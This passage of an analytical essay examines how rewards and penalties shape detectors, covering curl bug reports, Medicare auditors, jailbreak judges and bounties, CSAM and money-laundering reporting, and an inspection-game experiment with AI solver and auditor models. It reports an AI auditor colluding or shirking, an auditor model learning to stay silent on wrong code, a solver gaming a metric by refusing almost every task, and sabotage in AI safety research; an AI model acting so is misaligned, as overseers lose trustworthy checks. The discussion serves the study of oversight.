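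Curl paid for neither review, so its old bounty can't explain the exaggerated labels. Anthropic benefits commercially when its models find vulnerabilities, but the models may have trouble judging how serious a bug is, as Stenberg says human reporters also do. Other AI-assisted reviews of curl produced similar lists. In June, a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code, probably using OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, says the team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability at that point.

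A count of findings would also not have shown which result was most important. In September, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's device. Curl rated the flaw high severity, its first such rating since October 2023, and brought forward its next release. A flat bounty would have paid the same for it as for each of the five minor flaws in the November list.

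### Medicare's recovery auditors

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, has paid auditors per finding on a much larger scale. Private firms called recovery auditors review claims that Medicare has already paid to hospitals and doctors, and earn a percentage of any improper payment they find. A trial began in 2005, and Congress made the scheme permanent the following year. In the first nationwide contracts, the auditors' share ranged from 9% to 12.5% for most types of claim, so an auditor who found that a hospital had been overpaid by $10,000 would earn $900 to $1,250.

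Under the permanent scheme, an auditor has to return the fee if the hospital wins an appeal at any level. During the trial, auditors had to return it only if the hospital won at the first level.

Returning the fee removes the reward for a false finding but adds no penalty. Suppose an auditor earns $1,000 for a finding and spends $50 writing it up and defending it. If hospitals appeal every false finding and always win, the auditor still gains on average from any finding with more than a 5% chance of being right. If they appeal only half of the false findings, the auditor keeps an average of $500 for each one, so it would be profitable to report even a finding that is certainly wrong.

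Hospitals have good reasons not to appeal. If an appeal takes $300 of staff time and has a 60% chance of recovering a disputed $400, the expected recovery is $240, which is less than the appeal costs. Small false findings can therefore survive even when the rules for returning fees are strict. Curl's maintainers, by contrast, examined every report before anyone was paid.

Medicare's recovery auditors found improper payments totaling $1.3 billion in about half of the claims they reviewed in fiscal years 2010 and 2011, according to *Medicare Recovery Audit Contractors and CMS's Actions to Address Improper Payments* (2013), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services. Hospitals and other providers appealed about 6% of the overpayment findings and won 44% of those appeals.

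Hospitals and the government have drawn different conclusions from figures like these. The American Hospital Association emphasises the share of appeals that hospitals win, which suggests that auditors are often wrong. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, emphasises the share of all findings that are overturned on appeal. The two shares are very different in the inspector general's figures.

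| Out of 1,000 overpayment findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Appealed | 60 |
| Overturned | About 26 |
| Overturned as a share of appeals | 44% |
| Overturned as a share of all findings | 2.6% |

Neither percentage is the auditors' error rate. Hospitals presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate across all findings is probably lower than 44%. Treating 2.6% as the error rate means assuming that every unappealed finding was right and that hospitals lost every undecided appeal. Measuring the error rate would require an independent check of a random sample of all findings, whether or not they were appealed.

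It is also hard to tell how many of the errors the percentage fee caused. The inspector general's earlier report, *Improvements Are Needed at the Administrative Law Judge Level of Medicare Appeals* (2012), found that judges at the third level of appeal decided 56% of cases fully in the appellant's favour. That figure covers all kinds of Medicare appeals, not just those against recovery auditors, so appellants can evidently win often even when no auditor has earned a percentage. A fair test would give similar claims to auditors paid a percentage and auditors paid a fixed fee, then have someone else check both groups' findings.

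CMS changed the incentives after years of complaints. In December 2014, it announced that new contracts would make auditors wait for their fee until the second level of appeal was over. Auditors would also have to keep the share of findings overturned at the first level below 10% and show at least 95% accuracy in separate checks. The accuracy requirement matters most for small claims because it applies even when a hospital decides an appeal isn't worth the trouble.

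Even a large recent experiment lacks similar evidence about AI auditors. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) chose not to pay their auditors for successful detection and didn't test the effect of a bonus.

### Counting successful attacks on AI models

A red team tests an AI model by trying to make it break its rules. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that get a forbidden answer. A security firm that sells these tests, or a researcher who publishes a new method, looks more impressive when the percentage is high. When there are thousands of answers, people can't read them all, so an automatic judge, often another language model, usually decides which attempts succeeded.

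If the judge is lenient, most of the successes a red team reports can be false positives. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts, and 20 of them get an answer that would really help someone do harm. A judge that recognises all 20 but also accepts 15% of the 980 failures will count 167 successes, a rate of 16.7% when the true rate is 2%. A stricter judge that recognises 18 of the real successes and accepts 1% of the failures would count about 28 successes in the same attempts, or 2.8%.

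Many tests count a question as a success if any one of several attempts works, so each extra attempt is another chance for the judge to accept a failure by mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, it has about an 87% chance of accepting at least one of 100 failed attempts at the same question. A red team that keeps trying until the judge accepts an attempt may therefore find a weakness in the judge rather than in the model.

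*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that this kind of inflation was common. The automatic judges in earlier research rated attacks as more effective than human graders did. Some counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if vague, wrong or useless. The paper's own judge also scores how specific and convincing an answer is, and its scores were closer to those of human graders.

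*GuidedBench* (2025) gives its judge a list of the points a harmful answer to each question would need to contain. Some attack methods had reported success rates above 90% in earlier tests, but none did better than about 30% on this benchmark. It also uses its own questions, which may be harder, so stricter judging probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Both papers tested models that are now old, so their percentages are weak evidence about current models, but lenient judges are a problem whichever model is attacked.

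An inflated success rate can mislead a developer just as an inflated flag count can. If a developer tightens a filter and the rate falls from 16.7% to 15%, the drop may come entirely from answers that were never dangerous. A judge can also be too strict and reject harmful answers that are incomplete but still useful to an expert. People with relevant knowledge would find both kinds of error by grading a random sample of accepted and rejected answers.

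### How AI developers pay for successful attacks

AI developers' own bounties mostly don't pay per success. Anthropic's early bounty, described above, required a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, the company opened a public test with eight questions. It offered $10,000 to the first person to get past all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single method. It paid $55,000 in total.

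OpenAI used similar rules for a bounty on biological risks in 2025. It offered $25,000 for the first single method that worked on all ten of its questions, and $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten with a combination of methods. It could also pay smaller amounts for partial success. Participants had to apply and be accepted, so the company could limit how many people's claims it had to check.

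These rules make it unprofitable to send many weak reports. Someone who sends 50 answers to the same question, or splits one method into small variations, earns no more than someone who sends one report. The full set of questions also makes a judge's error matter less, because one wrongly accepted answer isn't enough to win.

The same rules can discourage useful reports. A researcher who gets past nine of ten questions has found a serious weakness but may earn nothing, and may prefer to keep the method private while working on the last one. If the prize goes to the first success, people who expect others to be faster also have little reason to take part. A developer that receives no winning entry therefore can't assume that its filter has no important weaknesses. It could reduce this problem by promising a smaller, fixed payment for partial results that its own staff reproduce, though it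 would then have more reports to check.

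## What happens when a miss is punished and a false flag costs nothing?

Under the decision rule, a fine for misses lowers the threshold for flagging just as a bonus for catches does, and nothing raises it if mistaken flags carry no penalty. US technology companies face roughly these incentives when they report suspected sexual images of children, as do banks when they report suspected money laundering.

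### Amazon's million false reports

In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of files from the public web before training its AI models on them. The scan flagged 1,098,047 images and videos as possible child sexual abuse material. Amazon removed them from its training data and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress established to collect such reports and share them with the police. After human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 of the flagged files (0.40%) and withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports.

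The scan compared each file with a database of known abuse images. The software turns a file into a short code, called a hash, and looks for a matching code in the database. The simplest hashes match only if two files are identical, so anyone can defeat them by cropping a picture. Perceptual hashes give similar pictures similar codes, and the operator decides how close two codes must be to count as a match. A looser setting catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. No setting finds new abuse images, because they aren't in the database.

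An Amazon spokesperson said that the company "intentionally" used "an over-inclusive threshold" and that many of the matches were false, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data*, a Bloomberg investigation from January 2026.

If the scan covered two billion files, it flagged about 0.05% of the harmless ones, similar to the refusal rate of the newest chatbot filter described earlier. But only about one file in 457,000 was a confirmed match, so false alarms still outnumbered real finds.

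Human reviewers verify matches in Amazon's photo-storage service, and the company reported 21,437 images in 2025. For the training data, however, Amazon seems to have sent the reports first and reviewed the files afterwards.

Even the correct reports were of little use at first. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tip line, told Bloomberg that Amazon's reports contained almost nothing about where the material came from, so nobody could trace it or have it taken down. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) says it has since given NCMEC the web addresses of confirmed files where it had them. It also says extra filtering has substantially reduced false positives, but it doesn't say by how much, or whether the new system misses more real images.

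### How the count became a claim about AI-generated images

Companies tick the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's reporting form for several reasons. The image may be AI-generated, a user may have asked a chatbot for such an image, or, as in Amazon's case, a scan of training data may have matched a photograph of a real child.

NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon sent 380,000 of the 2025 reports. The New York Times published the figures under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet, and a press release for a US Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that such material was spreading at an alarming rate. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, this misunderstanding lasted six months, until Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated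 images. If Amazon's confirmation rate for the full year also held for the first half, only about 1,500 of its 380,000 reports concerned abuse images of any kind.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied these reports, made a similar mistake in her letter, which treated all 380,000 as true matches. She corrected this in an update after a contact at NCMEC pointed her to the passage on Amazon's false positives in Bloomberg's article. NCMEC told her it had learned of the false positives only the week before. It couldn't have found them by checking, because Amazon's reports included neither the files nor their hashes.

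Pfefferkorn blames both organisations. NCMEC had known for at least a year that companies used the box in different ways, and Amazon could have explained at the start that its reports came from a deliberately loose scan of training data. Reports from Amazon's AI division had risen from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to over 2,000 a day, but a rise in flags doesn't show that abuse material has become more common.

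### Was Amazon right to be cautious?

Amazon defends itself by saying it took a "deliberately cautious approach" to avoid missing anything. This is a good argument for removing files from the training data. A company with billions of files loses almost nothing by discarding a million harmless ones, while a model trained on abuse images might become better at producing them.

That argument is weaker for reporting the same files. A false report takes time from people looking for children in danger, not from Amazon. The company could have used the loose threshold to decide what to remove, then reviewed the matches to decide what to report. At ten seconds a file, reviewing all of them would take about 3,050 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Amazon did eventually review them, so it was feasible.

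A full assessment would also require knowing how many of the 4,376 confirmed files a stricter threshold would have caught, which Amazon hasn't published. If it would have caught nearly all of them, the loose setting added a great many false reports and very few confirmed files.

### The REPORT Act and Meta's reports

Under US law, online companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material they know about, but they don't have to search for it. The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, such as an adult pressing a child for sexual images. It also raised the maximum fines for companies that knowingly and wilfully fail to report.

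| Company | First failure | Later failures |
|---|---|---|
| Any size, before the Act | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Under 100 million monthly users | $600,000 | $850,000 |
| At least 100 million monthly users | $850,000 | $1,000,000 |

The law sets no fine for a mistaken report and protects companies from most lawsuits over the reports they file. An honest miss isn't supposed to be fined either, because the fine applies only to wilful failures to report. A company's lawyers may still prefer to report doubtful cases, since a decision not to report could later look wilful. That may have influenced Amazon, but the company hasn't said so, and abuse images in its training data would have damaged its reputation even if there were no fine.

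Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sends NCMEC more reports than any of its peers, including over 2.6 million in the last three months of 2025. NCMEC passes many reports to regional police task forces, and investigators testified in 2026 that many of Meta's were unusable. In its own letter to Grassley, Meta (2026) disputes NCMEC's description of its reporting but acknowledges several specific problems.

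| Problem | Meta's explanation | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate and near-duplicate reports in mid-2025 | It had expanded automatic scanning on Instagram | Fixes to reduce duplicates |
| Reports about "minors" who had said they were adults | A program had estimated that they were under 18 | Fuller explanations, more of the conversation and a warning label |
| Violent images with no link to child abuse | A fault in how its system bundled files | A fix in December 2025, then further checks |
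| A surge in enticement reports from 2024 | The REPORT Act was partly responsible | A separate category for less serious cases |

A correct report can still be unusable. Meta's program may have been right that some self-described adults were children, but police told the company that its reports didn't explain the estimate well enough to get a judge's permission to request records. Measuring precision alone would not reveal this problem. Meta also says it wasn't responsible for all of the burden on the task forces, because NCMEC's software wrongly sent less serious reports straight to them. According to the company, fixing this error cut the number of reports reaching the task forces by about 45%, excluding reports about abuse images.

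Investigators can see that a report is useless to them, but they can only infer whether Meta sent it to protect itself from fines. Meta's statement that the Act partly drove the surge is better evidence that the law mattered, although a company under criticism has a reason to blame the law. Besides raising the fines, the Act created a duty to report enticement, so Meta would have had to send many of the extra reports even if the fines had stayed the same.

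A simple before-and-after comparison of reports about abuse images would mix the effect of higher fines with a change in counting. Meta began to combine reports about copies of the same viral image, which contributed to a drop in its total in 2024. The comparison would otherwise be useful, because the duty to report abuse images already existed and only the fines rose.

### How a higher fine can lead to fewer prosecutions

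Since 1996, US banks have had to file a suspicious activity report on any transaction they suspect is criminal. Regulators fine banks for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting honest customers. One bank mistakenly reported Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) uses a mathematical model to show how such fines can backfire. In the model, a bank decides whether to monitor a transfer and whether to report it. The bank can't be certain whether the transfer is money laundering, and it can't later prove how suspicious the transfer looked at the time. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and then decides how hard to investigate.

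To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose 100 of 1,000 transfers are money laundering. A bank monitoring them sees a warning sign in 80 of those 100 and in 180 of the 900 honest ones. So 260 transfers look suspicious, and each has a 31% chance of being money laundering. The other 740 look ordinary, and each has a 2.7% chance.

If the bank reports only the suspicious transfers, the government investigates them harder. Suppose its chance of uncovering the truth about a transfer is twice the chance that the transfer is money laundering. That is about 62% for a reported transfer and 5.4% for an unreported one. Monitoring costs the bank $20 per transfer, and each report costs it $50 in staff time. The bank pays a fine only when the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, so its expected fine for not reporting an ordinary-looking transfer is

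2.7% × 5.4% × the fine

With a fine of $20,000, the expected fine for not reporting an ordinary-looking transfer is about $29. A report costs $50, so the bank saves money by not filing one. With a fine of $50,000, the expected fine rises to about $73, so the bank reports ordinary-looking transfers as well.

| Fine | What the bank does | Reports | Laundering cases prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Doesn't monitor, because it would rather risk the fine | 0 | 20 |
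| $20,000 | Monitors and reports suspicious transfers | 260 | 50 |
| $50,000 | Monitors and reports every transfer | 1,000 | 20 |

In each case, the government uncovers the truth about 200 transfers. When the bank reports nothing or everything, the government can't tell which transfers are suspicious, so only about 20 of the 200 turn out to be money laundering. When the bank reports selectively, about 50 do. The government also spends more in that case, because thorough investigations are disproportionately expensive in the model. The $50,000 fine is worse than the $1,000 one, since the bank spends $70,000 on monitoring and reports without helping the government catch anyone.

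The change is so abrupt because a transfer in the model looks either suspicious or ordinary. Real transfers vary in how suspicious they look, so as the fine rose, banks would probably add weaker cases gradually instead, and investigators would learn less and less from each report.

### Why cheap reports make the problem worse

In this model, only the cost of filing discourages a bank from reporting everything. US officials estimated that a bank spent between half an hour and three hours on a report. If software reduced the cost in the example from $50 to $5, the bank would report every transfer even with the $20,000 fine.

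A smaller fine wouldn't solve this, because with $5 reports it would have to be below about $3,400 to keep the bank from reporting everything, but above about $4,900 to make monitoring worthwhile. Takáts warned that technology would probably make reports cheaper and so encourage banks to file too many. Amazon's scan is an extreme case, because a program can send a million reports for almost nothing.

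His main remedy is a fee for each report. In the example, a $45 fee would raise the cost of a $5 report back to $50, and a bank facing the $20,000 fine would again report selectively. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, so that banks would still have a reason to be selective without paying more overall. But the fee applies to true reports as well as false ones, so if it is too high, banks may stop reporting cases that matter or stop monitoring altogether.

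Where reports are costly enough, lower fines can work by themselves. Takáts also suggests a safe harbour, in which supervisors promise not to fine a bank with a good reporting record for a certain period. He concludes that fines should fall when money laundering becomes more harmful. The government will then investigate harder and be more likely to discover a miss, so the same fine puts more pressure on the bank. By this reasoning, raising fines after September 11, 2001, was a mistake.

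Takáts finds some support for the model in US data. Fines and restitution payments for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, the US agency that receives the reports complained that banks increasingly believed they could stay out of trouble by filing more of them, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

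These trends fit the model, but they also fit other explanations. Takáts had no comparison group of banks whose fines stayed the same, and prosecutors may have changed their priorities after 2001. His figures also count a prosecution only if money laundering was the most serious offence, so they would leave out a case where a report helped to convict a drug dealer of a more serious crime. The agency's complaint is more direct evidence of defensive reporting, but it doesn't show that the extra reports caused prosecutions to fall.

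### Inspections of Italian banks

If banks respond to pressure only by reporting weaker suspicions, the share of useful reports should fall. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues tested this in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (2019), using data on 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013. Supervisors inspected 325 of the banks in those years. The researchers compared each inspected bank's reports in the quarters before and after its inspection with those of similar banks that hadn't been inspected.

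Inspections increased the number of reports by about 18%. Italy's financial intelligence unit, the agency that receives the reports, rates the risk of each one from 0 to 5. High-risk and low-risk reports rose to a similar extent, and the high-risk share didn't change significantly. Nearly all of the increase came from banks that the supervisors took further action against, such as a letter of reprimand or a proposed fine.

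If inspected banks had only loosened their threshold for reporting, the share of reports that the agency rated high-risk should have fallen. It held steady, which suggests that the banks also looked harder or more skilfully for suspicious transfers. Banks also rate each report's risk themselves, and the share they rated high-risk rose by about seven percentage points after an inspection. Since the agency's ratings show no clear improvement, some banks may have begun to describe similar reports as more serious.

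The study has other limits. Supervisors didn't choose banks at random, and the comparison can adjust only for differences that appear in the data. The agency's ratings are also an early judgement and don't show whether a report led to a conviction. All four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy or its intelligence unit, which carried out the inspections. Still, the result is evidence that pressure on banks produces some useful reports.

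### Italian banks under risk-based rules

Another Italian study looks at a rule change for banks. They had originally reported transactions that met standard criteria, but from 2009 they had to judge the risk of each transaction using what they knew about the customer. Lawmakers hoped banks would send fewer useless reports without missing more real cases.

*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) concludes that banks began to report on weaker evidence. Reports rose relative to the volume of banking between 2009 and 2012. The intelligence unit dismissed 7.5% of the money-laundering reports it analysed in 2008, before the change, and 20.7% in 2009. The rate then fell to 13.1% in 2010 and 4.0% in 2011.

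The early rise fits Takáts's prediction, but the later fall doesn't obviously fit it. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute the fall to a new computer system at the intelligence unit. If they are right, the dismissal rate partly measures how the unit processes reports, so it is a doubtful guide to what banks were sending. The early rise could have had a similar cause, because the unit was then struggling with a backlog.

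Their measure of how much evidence banks required is also indirect. They calculated it from the number of reports relative to recorded crimes, so when reports rise faster than crimes, banks appear to have lowered their standards. The same pattern would appear if banks had become better at spotting money laundering. The study also concludes that banks missed fewer cases, but that conclusion comes from a theoretical model because there was no data on misses.

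### The Dutch exception

The Netherlands adopted similar rules in 2005, and the number of reports appeared to fall. Unger and van Waarden (2009) found in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* that reports from all sources except money-transfer firms fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. In the United States, reports from banks and similar institutions rose from 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007.

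Dutch reports also seemed good. The Dutch intelligence unit judged 48% of the banks' 5,900 reports in 2007 suspicious enough to pass to prosecutors. Unger and van Waarden add that the Netherlands had many more money-laundering convictions than the United States in relative terms. They attribute the contrast to legal culture. American regulators and courts rely on severe penalties and lawsuits, so banks report defensively, whereas Dutch regulators and companies tend to settle problems through informal cooperation.

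The fall in Dutch reports can't be attributed entirely to changes in how banks judged risk. The new rules also raised the threshold for reporting certain transactions from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have reduced the count by itself. The total including money-transfer firms rose to 214,040 in 2007, mainly because two large firms had come under the reporting duty. Excluding money-transfer firms is reasonable because they report many very small payments, but the agencies still had to process their reports. Conviction rates also depend on police, prosecutors and courts, so they can't show by themselves that the banks' reports had improved.

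The decline among banks didn't last either. The Dutch central bank, DNB, later reported that banks were working harder to comply with the law and that their reports of unusual transactions had "risen sharply". Dutch legal culture presumably hadn't changed much in the meantime, so it can't be the whole explanation.

### Why more pressure can help in one place and harm in another

In Takáts's model, raising low fines makes banks start monitoring and increases prosecutions, so more pressure doesn't always make reports worse. Many Italian banks may have been at the stage where more pressure helps. Half of the quarterly counts in Gara and colleagues' data were two reports or fewer, and inspectors had found faults in the reporting of 77 banks. A bank that files almost nothing can probably find some good cases if a supervisor makes it look. The United States may already have passed that stage.

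Italian supervisors also let a bank explain why it didn't report a transaction, and they propose a penalty only if they find its reasons inadequate. A bank that records its reasoning can therefore defend a sensible decision not to report. In the model, the bank has no such defence, so it protects itself by reporting more. Neither Gara and colleagues nor Unger and van Waarden tested what happens when only the size of the fine changes, so the model's central prediction remains untested in both countries.

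It also matters whether a report can show how serious or doubtful a case is. Takáts assumes that a bank can only report or stay silent, so every extra report makes the others less informative. But an Italian bank can send a doubtful case with a low risk score, and the intelligence unit then adds its own rating, so investigators can start with the most serious cases even if the total has grown. Meta's separate category for less serious conversations has the same purpose. NCMEC couldn't sort Amazon's reports this way because true and false matches looked the same to it.

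Even with better sorting, false suspicion still harms customers. DNB's *Fight against money laundering must be more focused* (2022) warns that some banks, in trying to keep out criminals, have refused or excluded customers unnecessarily. A bank that fears a fine has little reason to consider the harm to those customers, just as Amazon didn't suffer from NCMEC's wasted time.

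## Does rewarding detection reduce misconduct?

More reports are useful only if they lead to less misconduct. Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether people break fewer rules when enforcers earn money for catching them. Their models conflict, mainly because they differ on whether an enforcer considers that looking harder leaves fewer violations to catch.

### The case for paying enforcers for success

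Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, made the classic case for rewarding detection. An employer can pay enforcers well and check their performance, so that honest work is worth more to them than corruption. The employer can also pay them for results. Adamson and Rentschler (2021), in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime*, quote Becker and Stigler as preferring an incentive that "rewards success".

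One reason to pay inspectors by results is to make bribery unprofitable. Suppose a factory saves $10,000 by dumping waste illegally, and the fine is $15,000. An inspector on a fixed salary gains nothing by reporting the factory and might accept $1,000 to keep quiet. If the inspector receives the fine, only a bribe of more than $15,000 is worth accepting, and the factory would rather pay the fine. Agarwal and colleagues are similarly concerned that an AI model auditing another model's work might collude with it or deliberately do a poor job.

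Becker and Stigler also proposed letting private enforcers prosecute offenders and keep the fines. An enforcer who lost a case would have to pay the defendant's legal expenses, so the plan penalized false accusations. Landes and Posner replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975) that private enforcement is clearly better in fewer areas than Becker and Stigler believed.

Looking for violations takes effort, so a monitor that is neither paid for catching them nor penalized for missing them has no financial reason to look.

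### The inspection game

Economists often study this problem with a model called the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to inspect. Agarwal and colleagues apply it to two AI models, a solver and an auditor. The solver answers tasks and may misbehave, for example by giving a persuasive but wrong answer. The auditor decides whether to send each answer for a thorough check. In the basic version, the check is always right, and the auditor can't tell good answers from bad ones beforehand.

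The auditor earns a catch reward if the check exposes misconduct and pays a false-alarm penalty if the answer was compliant. It also pays the audit cost in both cases. If a is the share of answers that comply, an audit earns on average

(1 − a) × catch reward − a × false-alarm penalty − audit cost

If this amount is positive, the auditor gains by checking everything, and the solver then does better to comply. If it is negative, the auditor gains by checking nothing, and the solver does better to misbehave. Neither player has a reason to change only when the amount is zero, which happens when

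a = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm penalty)

With a catch reward of 10, an audit cost of 1 and a false-alarm penalty of 2, the compliant share is 9/12, or 75%. The remaining 25% equals the flagging threshold that the earlier decision rule gives for these payments.

The solver must also be indifferent between complying and misbehaving. If it gains 2 by misbehaving and loses 10 if caught, it is indifferent when the auditor checks 20% of answers. Game theorists call this balance a mixed equilibrium because both players sometimes do one thing and sometimes the other. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers in this equilibrium under three sets of payments.

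| Auditor's payments | Compliant share | Violations | Answers checked | Violations caught | Compliant answers checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch reward 10, false-alarm penalty 2 | 75% | 250 | 200 | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| Catch reward 20, false-alarm penalty 2 | 86% | 136 | 200 | 27 | 173 | 14% |
| Catch reward 10, false-alarm penalty 5 | 60% | 400 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40% |

Doubling the catch reward nearly halves both violations and catches, so an employer who looked only at catches would conclude that the larger reward had failed.

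In this model, raising the false-alarm penalty, the usual remedy for excessive flagging, has the opposite effect. It weakens deterrence, so the solver misbehaves more often. Precision rises from 25% to 40% and the auditor catches more violations, but only because of this increase in misconduct.

Raising the solver's penalty doesn't change how often it misbehaves. If the penalty for getting caught is 20 instead of 10, the auditor needs to check only 10% of answers to keep the solver indifferent between breaking the rules and following them, and a quarter of the answers still break the rules. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, explains that in such games each side's rewards and penalties affect only the other side's behaviour.

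According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary of laboratory experiments, higher punishments lead to fewer inspections, as the theory predicts, but they also deter offenders more than it predicts. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) attributes this deterrence to people being able to reason only a few steps ahead about what an opponent will do.

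### False accusations can weaken deterrence

In the basic game, a false alarm lowers the auditor's payoff but doesn't harm the solver, because the check always clears a compliant answer. If the check sometimes wrongly fails a compliant answer, the solver may be punished even when it complies, so it has less reason to comply.

Agarwal and colleagues include this possibility in a more general version of their model. If the solver always carries out its choice correctly, complying is worthwhile when

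audit rate × (t − f) × penalty > gain from misbehaving

Here t is the share of checked violations that the check flags, and f is the share of checked compliant answers that it flags. With the earlier penalty of 10 and gain of 2, a perfect check deters misconduct once the auditor checks more than 20% of answers. The table shows how this threshold changes if the check flags 90% of violations but also flags some compliant answers.

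| Compliant answers wrongly condemned | Audit rate needed to deter misconduct |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 75% | No rate is high enough |

Penalizing the auditor for false flags could therefore strengthen deterrence if the auditor then brought better evidence and fewer innocent solvers were punished. In Adamson and Rentschler's model of policing, officers investigate badly when the penalty for wrongful arrest is very low, and raising it reduces both crime and false convictions. Beyond some point, a higher penalty still reduces false arrests but leads to more crime.

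A large catch reward can also produce full compliance. As with the noisy judge described earlier, the auditor may find it worthwhile to check every answer even when all of them comply, which gives the solver good reason to keep complying. The drawback is that if the solver also makes no honest mistakes, every rewarded catch is false.

### Why the balance between solver and auditor doesn't hold

If the solver and auditor move away from the mixed equilibrium, nothing brings them back to it. Suppose the payments are those in the first row of the earlier table, and compliance rises from 75% to 80%. The auditor now loses 0.6 per audit on average, so training makes it check less often. When it checks only 15% of answers, the expected punishment for misbehaving is 1.5, less than the gain of 2, so training makes the solver misbehave more. If compliance falls to 60%, the auditor earns 1.8 per audit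 on average and starts checking more again.

The two models can keep repeating this cycle. An employer might find very little misconduct at one point and a lot after a few more weeks of training, without having changed any of the rewards.

Full compliance isn't stable either. If every answer complies, each audit lowers the auditor's total reward by 3, because the deductions for auditing and for a false alarm both apply and there is no catch reward to offset them. The auditor learns to stop checking, which makes misbehaviour worthwhile again. Raising the catch reward doesn't help while every answer complies, because there is nothing to catch.

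Agarwal and colleagues propose changing the rewards during training to keep the auditor checking even when the solver mostly behaves.

### An experiment with changing rewards

The researchers tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a seven-billion-parameter coding model, using one as the solver and the other as the auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor then either stayed silent or wrote a single test that a correct program would pass and the solver's program would fail. They used the tasks' own tests to check whether each program was correct.

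In each of 80 training rounds, an automatic controller chose one of eight sets of rewards. One set raised the reward for a catch from 1 to 1.7 and lowered the main penalty for a false alarm from 1 to 0.55. Another did roughly the reverse, and others changed what the solver earned for declining a task or lost when the auditor caught it. The controller favoured sets that had recently led to good results but kept trying the rest. The table shows how often the solver gave a wrong answer on tasks kept out of training.

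| Training method | Wrong answers, as a share of all attempts and refusals |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

Most of the improvement seems to have come from declining difficult tasks. When the researchers forced the trained solver to answer every task, it failed on 58%, not much below its 61.9% rate of wrong answers before training. But it was good at choosing which tasks to decline, since its forced answers to the ones it had declined were wrong 86% of the time.

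The share of wrong answers is also easy to game. In another run, the researchers trained a solver alone and gave it a small reward for declining tasks. It declined 97.5% of them and gave wrong answers to only 1%. By this measure it would be the best model in the experiment, although it solved almost no tasks.

On 400 tasks from a different benchmark, changing the rewards reduced wrong answers to 57%, from 84% under the fixed rewards of 0 or 1. But the solver declined so often that it solved fewer tasks overall. It also scored worse than the untrained model on the scale the researchers had set, where a correct answer counts for much more than a refusal.

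The experiment doesn't show that raising the reward for catches reduced the errors, because the controller changed several rewards at once. At the end of training, the controller estimated almost the same value for the set of rewards that encouraged flagging (0.266) as for the set that discouraged false alarms (0.267). Each version also had only one training run, so another run might give a different result. A wrong program is usually an unintentional mistake, so the results may not carry over to a model that breaks rules deliberately.

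The run with fixed default rewards gives clearer evidence that auditors can stop checking. About halfway through training, the auditor stayed silent on 99.7% of programs. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct programs had become common, so the auditor had too little reason to check.

That explanation is incomplete, because about 60% of the solver's answers to the held-out tasks were still wrong at the end. Silence was also the safest choice under the default rewards. The auditor earned 1 point for catching a bug and lost 2 for writing an unusable test, but lost nothing by staying silent about a wrong program. If a third of its tests were unusable, it would earn nothing on average even if all the others caught a bug. A small model that struggles to write tests might therefore learn to stay silent even when many programs are wrong.

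### When a higher reward leads to more misconduct

*Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) changes the order of moves in the basic inspection game so that the inspector chooses first and the potential offender then responds. With this order, giving the inspector a stronger incentive to enforce the law increases the number of offences, which is the opposite of the basic game's result.

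An invented example shows how this can happen. An auditor announces what share of an AI company's tasks it will check. The agents vary in how much they gain from breaking a rule, so checking half the tasks deters half the violations, and checking 90% deters 90%. The auditor loses 1 point for each check and 9 points for each violation, caught or not, because the company blames it for the damage.

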